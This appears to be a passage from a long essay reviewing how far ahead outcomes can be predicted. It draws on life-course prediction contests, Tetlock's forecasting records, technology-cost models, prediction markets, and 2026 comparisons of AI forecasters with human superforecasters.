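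The survey missed something in the early lives of other children. Lola's average was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. When she was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents later took them both in. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a predicted 2.71. She had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the most negative answer available, and it grouped her with children who were merely distant from their mothers. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out.

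A superintelligent forecaster could have known about Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights with her mother if somebody had asked the right questions. The death of Bella's father would have been harder to foresee. Medical records might have shown that he was at risk, but if he died in an accident, probably nothing recorded when Bella was nine could have revealed it. Charles's term in the basement would have been easy to foresee a month ahead but almost impossible six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues rightly treat such later events as impossible to measure, but their causes can sometimes be measured.

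The interviews cannot show how much of the error is of each kind. People can nearly always find a reason for bad grades after the fact, and many children with similar troubles may have done well. The researchers kept the interviewers from knowing each child's actual or predicted grades, but the families knew how school had gone. The interviews also did not turn up a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions; the missing facts seemed to differ from child to child.

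Predicting how a child's life will turn out is difficult even for a forecaster that could collect everything. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts about each child, there are 2 to the power 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model that uses only 1,000 facts and allows only pairs of them to interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate from about 2,000 training families. To do better, a superintelligent forecaster would need general knowledge of how lives unfold, much as a good teacher can interpret an unfamiliar child's situation without having seen thousands of identical ones. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that experts have such knowledge now, and think it is unclear whether they ever will.

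### More outcomes, more people and newer models

Outcomes beyond the six chosen for the Challenge also seem hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

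A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes mostly change slowly, so an earlier measurement largely predicts the later one. A model that used only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted height as well as the best of thousands of more complex models. Across all outcomes, the median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

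Outcomes about the parents were generally easier to predict than those about the children, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. The survey had asked the parents the same questions before, but that does not fully explain the difference. Adults' lives may also be more settled. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a similar pattern in science, where predictions of a researcher's future work are considerably worse for junior scientists than for senior ones. Cantrell and colleagues also found that scores combining several questions were more predictable than single answers, presumably because some of the noise cancels out. If 30% of the variation in a questionnaire score comes from how people happen to answer that day, even perfect knowledge of the underlying trait gives an R² of only 0.7. A low score in such a contest can therefore result from poor measurement of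 the outcome as well as from the unpredictability of people's lives.

All these results come from a few thousand families, and larger datasets might reveal patterns that are undetectable in small ones. Denmark keeps records on the jobs, income, health and homes of its whole population. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that processes each person's recorded events as a language model processes words. The paper used the model to predict when people would die and aspects of their personality. The results showed that the order of events in a life carries useful information, but they did not show how close the model came to the best possible forecast.

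A Dutch contest called PreFer later tested this approach against simpler methods on the same task. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict* that 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one part of the contest, they had a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. In the other, some of the teams had government registers covering nearly 6 million people.

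The contest scored models by F1, which combines two shares: how many of the people predicted to have a child did so, and how many of those who had a child the model identified. A perfect score is 1. The table also includes the score from predicting that everybody would have a child. That score depends only on the share of people who had one, which was 22% in the survey and 15% in the registers.

| Forecast | Survey | Registers |
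|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| A child for everybody | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Only 38% of the survey entries predicted who would have a child better than people's own answers about whether and when they wanted children. Those answers are a much stronger test than the demographic model, which does worse than predicting a child for everybody. Sivak and colleagues note that the best entries scored three times as high as the demographic model. The best survey model missed a third of the people who had a child, but 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did.

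The best entries in both parts used a well-established type of decision-tree model. A version of life2vec adapted to the Dutch registers scored 0.57, as did a large language model that received each life history as text. On the registers, accuracy improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases, although the teams had some 4 million. The lower proportion of births explains part of the registers' lower score. But on the same people, the survey model, which used their answers about what they planned to do, still did better than the model trained on decades of official records.

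This is some evidence for the detail-heavy view, because people already knew the decisive information and the registers had not collected it. *Large language models predict cognition and education* gives another example. Language models that read essays by members of a group born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Ordinary survey variables leave out most of what such an essay contains.

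Newer models may also use the existing data better. *LifeSentence* (2026), which trained a language model on surveys of about 65,000 people, reports beating traditional methods across 18 tasks. PreFer's tie between old and new methods therefore may not hold for other outcomes. Better models can raise a contest's best score without any change in the world.

### A ceiling calculated from biology

PreFer's most unusual feature is the ceiling in the last row of the table, which Sivak and colleagues derived from a simulation. Couples who are trying to have a child may succeed in the first month or only after years, some pregnancies end early, and contraception sometimes fails. The simulation included these events, with probabilities taken from medical research. Each simulated person had an age, a partner or none, and a fixed intention about having a child, which they were assumed to act on. A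 model that knew all three facts could therefore go wrong only because of the simulated chance events.

The highest possible F1 score for the survey depends heavily on how many births result from failed contraception. It is 0.94 if 1% of births do, and 0.86 if all unplanned births (about 17% in the Netherlands) are counted as contraceptive failures. The best survey entry scored well below both limits, so reproductive chance alone cannot explain why the predictions failed.

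The true ceiling may be lower than these figures because the simulation leaves out other chance events, such as job loss, illness or separation, that can affect whether a person who wants a child has one. It may also be higher, because some of the apparent chance in conception reflects genes and health that doctors could measure. Sivak and colleagues think the data needed to remove most of the remaining chance, such as data on events in individual cells, will probably never be available. That seems right for a forecast made three years ahead, but a forecaster with access to a pregnancy test could predict most births several months ahead without any special intelligence.

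Unlike the Challenge, this calculation quantifies part of the irreducible uncertainty. This is possible because biologists know roughly how likely conception is in a given month, whereas nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a teenager will make friends who are a bad influence.

### Where a person will be in an hour

The highest estimate of predictability in this field comes from mobile phone records, not from repeated experiments or a prediction contest. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of records from 50,000 people, noting which phone mast each person was near in each hour. They estimated that a perfect algorithm could predict a typical person's location about 93% of the time.

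They began by measuring how much new information each hour brings, given everywhere the person has been so far. This quantity is called entropy, and it is low when the same sequences of places keep recurring. For a typical person it was about 0.8 bits, which is less than the uncertainty of a coin toss (1 bit). A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then turns the entropy S into an upper limit Π on the share of correct predictions among N possible places:

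S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the prediction will be right. The last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. With 64 possible places and Π at 0.93, the first two terms total about 0.37 bits and the last is about 0.42, which together roughly equal the observed 0.8 bits.

This figure depends greatly on the time step. Suppose a woman moves once every eight hours on average, each time picking one of ten places at random. A forecast that she will stay where she is will be right 87.5% of the time with hourly steps and 98% with ten-minute steps, even though her behaviour is the same. No forecast of where she will go when she next moves can be right more than 10% of the time. Gavin Smith and colleagues showed in 2014 that the limits for real people also change with the time step and the size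 of the areas on the map. Andrea Cuttone and colleagues later found that much of the apparent predictability comes from people staying put, and that people are much harder to predict when they move, partly because they often go somewhere new.

The 93% is also a limit only for a forecaster that sees nothing but the person's past locations. One that could read her diary would know about Thursday's dentist appointment, which no pattern in her movements could reveal. The limit applies only to forecasts of the next hour, and it assumes that the forecaster knows where she was in the last one. Where she will be at three o'clock on a Tuesday ten years from now depends on whether she has changed jobs, moved house or had children by then, and the contests show how hard those changes are to predict even a few years ahead.

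## Forecasting records: how accuracy falls with distance

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions at only one distance, about six years. Measuring how accuracy falls with distance requires asking similar questions about events one, five and 25 years away, then waiting to see what happens.

If people have forecast well at some distance, a superintelligent forecaster could do at least as well by asking them and copying their answers. A good record therefore gives a lower bound on the prediction horizon, but a bad one doesn't set an upper bound. The lower bound is safe only if the forecasters answered enough questions to rule out luck and if they beat a demanding baseline.

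### Political experts over one to five years

The best-known record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts between 1987 and 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each expert estimated the probabilities of outcomes in four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. The questions covered about 17 topics, such as whether the ruling party would keep its majority or whether economic growth would speed up. Short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and long-term ones usually for three to five.

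The scores come from *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tetlock split accuracy into calibration and discrimination. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. The last column shows discrimination as the share of variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured.

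| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 | 13% |

Accuracy fell with distance, but Muehlhauser notes that it fell less than he had assumed from how people describe it. The experts' short-term forecasts were already poor. Their Brier score was only 0.004 better than that of a baseline that used the true frequencies, and the long-term forecasts' score was 0.005 worse. These margins follow because a forecaster's Brier score equals the baseline's score plus the calibration error minus the discrimination.

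The experts still knew something about events three to five years away, but their probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average, which cancelled the benefit in their scores. This kind of error can be reduced. If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen 75% of the time, anyone who knows this can read her 90% as 75%. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, also reports that simply extending recent trends beat all the human forecasters in the study, as did formal statistical models. The experts' scores therefore understate what people could have predicted at the time.

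Tetlock has described these results in different ways. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes an article in which he and Michael Horowitz wrote that most experts forecasting five years ahead do only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps". In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious, and attributed this limit to the butterfly effect. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), his most recent account, says that the 2005 study contained no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile. The 2024 description fits the data best, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005.

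The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, quoted in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), argued in 2009 that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock's experts had done no better than ordinary newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that this was because the events were unpredictable, not because the experts lacked skill. But the experts also barely outdid non-experts when forecasting only one or two years ahead, and later tournaments showed that some people can forecast much better than that over a similar period.

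### Superforecasters over one year

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams for the following year. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their success.

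In a passage Kokotajlo quotes from *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. People often repeat a weaker version, that the superforecasters only matched the others. In a later seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as regular people did at about 80.

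Open Philanthropy describes similar evidence in a chart from an unpublished report by the team. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better than chance and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline at longer distances.

These figures show that the horizon depends on who is forecasting, but not how the advantage changes at longer range. If superforecasters gain a fixed 200 days or so on everyone else, the gain would hardly matter for a forecast ten years ahead. If they can forecast three times as far ahead, they would do as well at 15 years as others do at five. The tournament could not distinguish these possibilities because its forecasts were too short-range. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives their range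 as a few weeks to several months, and Muehlhauser puts most of them at one to six months.

Some of the improvement required no new facts. An hour of training in probability and common biases reduced volunteers' error by 6 to 11%. According to Tetlock, the project outperformed a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 to 30%, although the analysts had classified information. So the analysts could have removed part of their error by reasoning better about what they already knew, at least in forecasts over a few months.

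Comparing questions that stay open for different lengths of time can hide the effect of distance. The blogger niplav examined forecasts on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions. Forecasts made long before a question was settled were generally less accurate than later ones. But questions that stayed open longer tended to receive slightly more accurate forecasts, with a relationship close to zero. The likely reason is that people ask different things about the distant future. If many long-running questions concern dramatic changes that rarely happen, a forecaster can score well by predicting that nothing will change.

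### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's longest forecasting record began as a minor addition to his first study. In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions, along with 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border disputes. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

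Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. A country usually needs years to build a nuclear bomb and often leaves signs of the effort, whereas nobody expects to name the American president 25 years ahead. The table shows Brier scores. The skill in the last column is approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

| Subject and distance | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists | Specialists' skill |
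|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33% |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12% |

The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. But it also gives Sweden the same chance of building a bomb as North Korea. The non-specialists are a better comparison because they, like the specialists, knew that Sweden was less likely to build one. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate than the non-specialists. They had given an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years, compared with 52% from the non-specialists, and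 9% to countries that did not, compared with 13%.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how well the forecasters ranked the countries. When one country went nuclear within 25 years and another did not, the specialists' forecasts ranked the first as more likely to do so about 97% of the time, and the non-specialists' about 89%. The specialists' lead grew as the forecasts extended further ahead. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

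This is weaker evidence of 25-year foresight than it looks, because a question about the next 25 years also covers the next ten. The 25-year results include five nuclear declarations, with India's counted once and Pakistan's and North Korea's counted twice each because both groups of forecasters had been asked about them. Four of the five came within ten years of the forecast. The fifth was North Korea's test, 18 years after the 1988 forecasts, and only four specialists had made a forecast for it at that distance. The forecasters also deserve credit for the many countries they correctly expected to stay without nuclear weapons until the end of the period, but the successes depend heavily on these three countries.

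Forecasting scores also depend partly on luck, because history happens only once. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the true risk was close to 5%, 13% or zero.

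The border questions were harder, and knowing the subject well made no difference. A larger share of the changes also came late, with four of the nine after the tenth year. By year 25 the forecasters had lost most of their skill, so they were probably nearing the limit of how far ahead they could predict.

Part of their error was reducible even without new facts. If an event has the same chance f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

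1 − (1 − f)^T

A border with a 10% chance of changing in five years therefore has a 41% chance of changing in 25. Many forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the individual error at that distance was random. A superintelligent forecaster would raise its estimates by the right amount for longer periods and would avoid the random errors.

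Tetlock and colleagues extrapolate from the results by fitting a curve to the scores. The curve predicts that border forecasts will be no better than always answering 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that baseline after a century. But 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. The border forecasters had already lost most of their advantage over forecasts based on past frequencies at about 25 years.

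### Why long records are scarce

Muehlhauser looked for other collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very little he could learn from. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have more than a million people in 2000, but the scorers found figures only for other years.

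Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90%. Without a baseline, a long list of correct predictions may only show that the forecaster chose easy ones. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check the results.

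He commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the scoring produced strange results. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that would make up the deep-space communication network in 1985, but the scorers treated it as a prediction of when the network would first have those antennas. Since it already had them in 1972, they marked the forecast wrong by 13 years.

The shortage of long records is therefore weak evidence about whether long-range forecasting is possible, but it means forecasters have had few chances to learn which of their methods work over decades.

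### Technology costs as a random walk

Researchers can use past prices to test a forecasting rule at many distances at once, without waiting for new forecasts to come due. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies. They started from a generalised form of Moore's law, in which each technology's cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each year, at a rate that varies by technology.

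They describe the cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock of typical size K. In their full model, a shock in one year is correlated with the next. Without that complication, the forecast error is easy to derive.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the past m years and extends it τ years ahead. The shocks of those τ years add up, which contributes τK² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with an expected squared error of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies that error by τ², so the total is

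K² (τ + τ²/m)

With five years of past data, the typical error is about 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. If K is 0.1, or roughly 10% a year, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of about 2.7.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting. They made each forecast from only the data available at some past date and compared it with what happened next. If the model is right, errors for different technologies and forecast distances should follow the same distribution once each error is divided by the size the formula predicts. They report that the errors fit this pattern well. A forecaster can therefore say in advance how much to trust a cost forecast ten years ahead, even for a technology with a short history.

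Errors grow much more slowly here than in a chaotic system. Looking ten times further ahead multiplies the typical error by at most ten, so accuracy declines gradually, without the sharp limit found in weather forecasting. Some questions become easier with distance. Suppose a technology's cost falls by an average of 10% a year, with shocks of 15%, and the forecaster knows the drift. The technology has about a 75% chance of being cheaper in one year and an over 99.9% chance of being cheaper in 25 years, because the expected total decline grows 25-fold while the typical combined effect of the shocks grows only fivefold. Extending the trend line gives the same answer, though, so a superintelligent forecaster would have little advantage on that question.

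A superintelligent forecaster could gain more on the exact cost. In the ten-year forecast based on five years of data, the unknown drift causes two thirds of the expected squared error. A forecaster who understood the technology well enough to know its true drift would avoid all of that. The remaining third comes from shocks, which are random in the model but may not be in the world. A forecaster who knew about a planned factory or a coming shortage of materials might foresee one. The formula gives the expected error of trend lines, and forecasters with better information could do better.

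A forecaster could also use data on how much of the technology people have produced. Under Wright's law, cost falls as total production grows, while Moore's law depends only on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules, using five past data points for each forecast. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. So most of the error had some cause other than production, and the comparison doesn't show whether anyone could have found it.

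### "Too misty to compute"

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that every forecaster faces a time frame beyond which "things become too misty to compute any more". Exact simulation takes exponentially more computation the further ahead one looks, and the errors of simplified models accumulate. Past that point, he wrote, more computing power doesn't help, which limits how useful intelligence can be.

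Sotala accepts that such limits exist but argues that people may be nowhere near them, so a machine might predict much further ahead than a person can. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which superforecasters, most with no special expertise in the questions, beat ordinary volunteers and professional analysts while forecasting further ahead. One key technique was to work out what would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no, then judge how likely each step was. Sotala expects that an AI could do this kind of mental simulation, and recognise patterns, better than people.

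He also draws on research into expertise, which finds that people need a subject with stable regularities and quick, clear feedback to become experts. Weather forecasters have both, because they face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often face new problems and may never learn the answers. Someone who forecasts 20 years ahead could hardly get three rounds of feedback in a career. The poor record of long-range forecasts may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice, which an AI might overcome by learning from many centuries of records.

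Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that they do little to restrict what AI could do in practice, and that an AI might even master subjects that are now too hard for people. His evidence does not establish that the limits matter so little. The gap between superforecasters and others shows that ordinary forecasters were below the ceiling on questions that closed within about a year. It does not show how far below the ceiling the superforecasters were, or whether anyone could do much better at 20 years. Lawrence's argument shows that errors grow, but not how far ahead they become too large for useful prediction. The two positions are compatible, and the dispute is about how far ahead useful prediction is possible, which neither of them measured.

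### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems offer a more direct test of whether the best people are near the limit of possible accuracy. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people on the same questions. In March 2026, the institute began reporting scores on a scale where a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and one with perfect foresight gets 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI scored 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

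The gap is larger than it looks from those figures. Good Judgment puts the superforecasters' Brier score at about 0.039, which fits an index calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). If so, the best AI's Brier score would be about 0.059, or about 50% more error than the superforecasters.

Metaculus compares AI systems with its professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in mid-2026, puts the top professionals at 36 on the site's scale. It estimates that the best AI systems were at about 31, counting the benefit of scaffolds (programs that guide a language model through a long research process). AI scores had been rising by about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up in about six months.

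Direct contests were closer. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete each season on about fifty questions. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten calls this a statistical dead heat. Metaculus forecasters gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. The first report of an AI winning a seasonal Cup came in September 2026. With so few questions, luck could explain much of any single win, including the earlier human ones.

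If AI systems become clearly more accurate than the best human forecasters, those forecasters were not at the limit of possible accuracy, contrary to what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect for geopolitical forecasting. If the systems level off at about the human level, the cause could be that limit or something they share with people, such as the same public sources.

Profits are a less reliable guide to how far ahead a forecaster can see. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat it, because the AI had already made the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. This fits AI Impacts' point that traders remove the patterns they exploit. An AI can also make money by checking hundreds of markets a week, without seeing further ahead than a careful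 person who checks one.

These results mostly cover forecasts of the next few months. A seasonal Cup needs questions that resolve within the season, and ForecastBench only started in 2024, so even its oldest forecasts are about two years old. Researchers could test an AI's longer-range forecasts on questions from the 1990s, but a fair test would need a model trained only on text written before each forecast date. Otherwise, its training text may include the answers.

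AI systems are making long-range forecasts that nobody can score yet. Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. An AI from the company FutureSearch estimated 7%, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. Preseen's AI forecast 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement might reflect knowledge, but all three could have relied on the same history of failed vaccines and made the same mistake about the next 14 years.

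## Attempts to put a number on the ceiling

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that skilled people are already close to the ceiling in forecasting world events. In their view, machines outdo people mainly in speed. Machines easily beat people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but few real-world tasks reward it. In many other tasks, they write, chance in the events causes a high "irreducible error", and people are already about as accurate as that error allows.

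"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate the size of the irreducible error or set a date for judging their prediction. They also admit that the prediction needs to be more precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. That allowance could determine whether the prediction holds. In Tetlock's first study, poor calibration cancelled the benefit of what the experts knew about events three to five years away, so an AI that only avoided such errors could beat people by a clear margin without knowing more about the world.

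AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some error is irreducible but nothing places the limit at the human level. Evolution did not select people for good Brier scores, and the best human performance keeps improving. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters without special tools. This exposes a gap in the argument but doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records by small margins, though they may be close to the limit of the human body. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that the room may not be large.

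In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance, as of 30 December 2025, that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The prediction would come true if an AI either beat superforecasters who worked without AI or got a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. Ren and Khoja read Narayanan and Kapoor as ruling this out for at least a decade. Both pairs could be right, because an AI might beat unaided superforecasters and still not beat a team with good tools.

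The evidence published by 1 December 2026, the day after the deadline, settled neither prediction. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had described a tie in July, though it compared AI with human forecasts from 2024. An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup in September, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates AI forecasters as at least as good as the best people. A tie would not fulfil Ren and Khoja's prediction. It would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's, which a clear and lasting AI lead would refute.

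A tie is also weaker evidence for a low ceiling than it seems, because an AI that mostly repeats the market price will be about as accurate as the market whether the ceiling is just above that level or far above it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten those prices, after allowing for the number of tests.

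### Markets against simple models

One way to look for the ceiling is to check how much more accurate forecasts become with extra effort. A prediction market pays people to find anything that others have missed, so if it barely beats a crude formula, there may be little left to find. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) made this comparison for more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

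For football, the researchers compared six methods, including two betting markets (one in Las Vegas and one on the website TradeSports) and two polls. For one poll, they asked 100 online workers each week for the chance that each team would win, paid them three cents per answer regardless of accuracy, and counted only the answers of people who said they were confident. The other poll averaged 1.4 million predictions from a contest that gave cash prizes for accuracy.

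The last two methods were formulas. The baseline gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of past games. The win-loss model also used each team's record over its last 16 games:

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins) / 2

If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won four, the model gave the home team a 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25) / 2, or 83%, chance of winning. It used no other information about the game, such as injuries or the weather.

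The researchers built the same two formulas for baseball. For films, the baseline forecast was an opening weekend of $8.1 million for every film, the average for recent films. The simple model used the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money.

The table shows the typical size of each method's errors, measured as the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and outcome). The researchers measured film revenue on a logarithmic scale because some films earn hundreds of times as much as others.

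| Quantity predicted | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: final difference in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball: whether the home team wins | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films: logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3% smaller than the simple model's in football and 6% smaller for films. In baseball the two errors were equal to two decimal places. The football market was only 1% better than the contest poll. Goel and colleagues also tried correcting the Las Vegas forecasts for which teams were playing, but this didn't improve them, so the market had no obvious bias to remove. They conclude that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

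The figures look different when the errors are squared and expressed as skill. In football, the simple model's skill is about 11% and the market's about 16%. For films, they are about 87% and 88%. The market's lead over the model is small in both cases, but the football market leaves more than four fifths of the baseline's error and the film market only about an eighth. The small lead shows that people with money at stake found little useful information beyond a few public numbers, but it can't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible. A forecaster that knew about an injury the team had kept secret, or had watched every training session, might find more.

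All these predictions were also short-range. The online workers forecast the coming weekend's games, and the film forecasts used market prices from the day before release. The study therefore measures how much forecasters knew just before the event, and does not directly show how quickly that knowledge declines at longer ranges.

Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection that football leagues keep teams too evenly matched for a good forecaster to gain much advantage. They repeated the comparison for the 37% of games in which one team had won at least nine of its last 16 games and the other had lost at least nine. The markets' lead was still small in these uneven games. The two markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the win-loss model, while the baseline's error rose to 15.1.

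*Prediction Without Markets* also gives some evidence from politics. Opinion polls, once corrected for their tendency to overstate the leader's chances, had beaten the Iowa Electronic Markets, an election betting market. A simple model based on the issue that voters cared about most had also beaten the markets at picking winners, but not at predicting vote shares. In a blog post of the same title, Goel (2010) nevertheless accepts that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

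### Reeves and Alexander

Daniel Reeves, one of the study's authors, drew a much broader conclusion from it in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* in July 2026. He writes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, because the systems involved are chaotic. In his view, even a superintelligence couldn't do much better than the simplest rule, such as giving the stronger team a 60% chance. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters.

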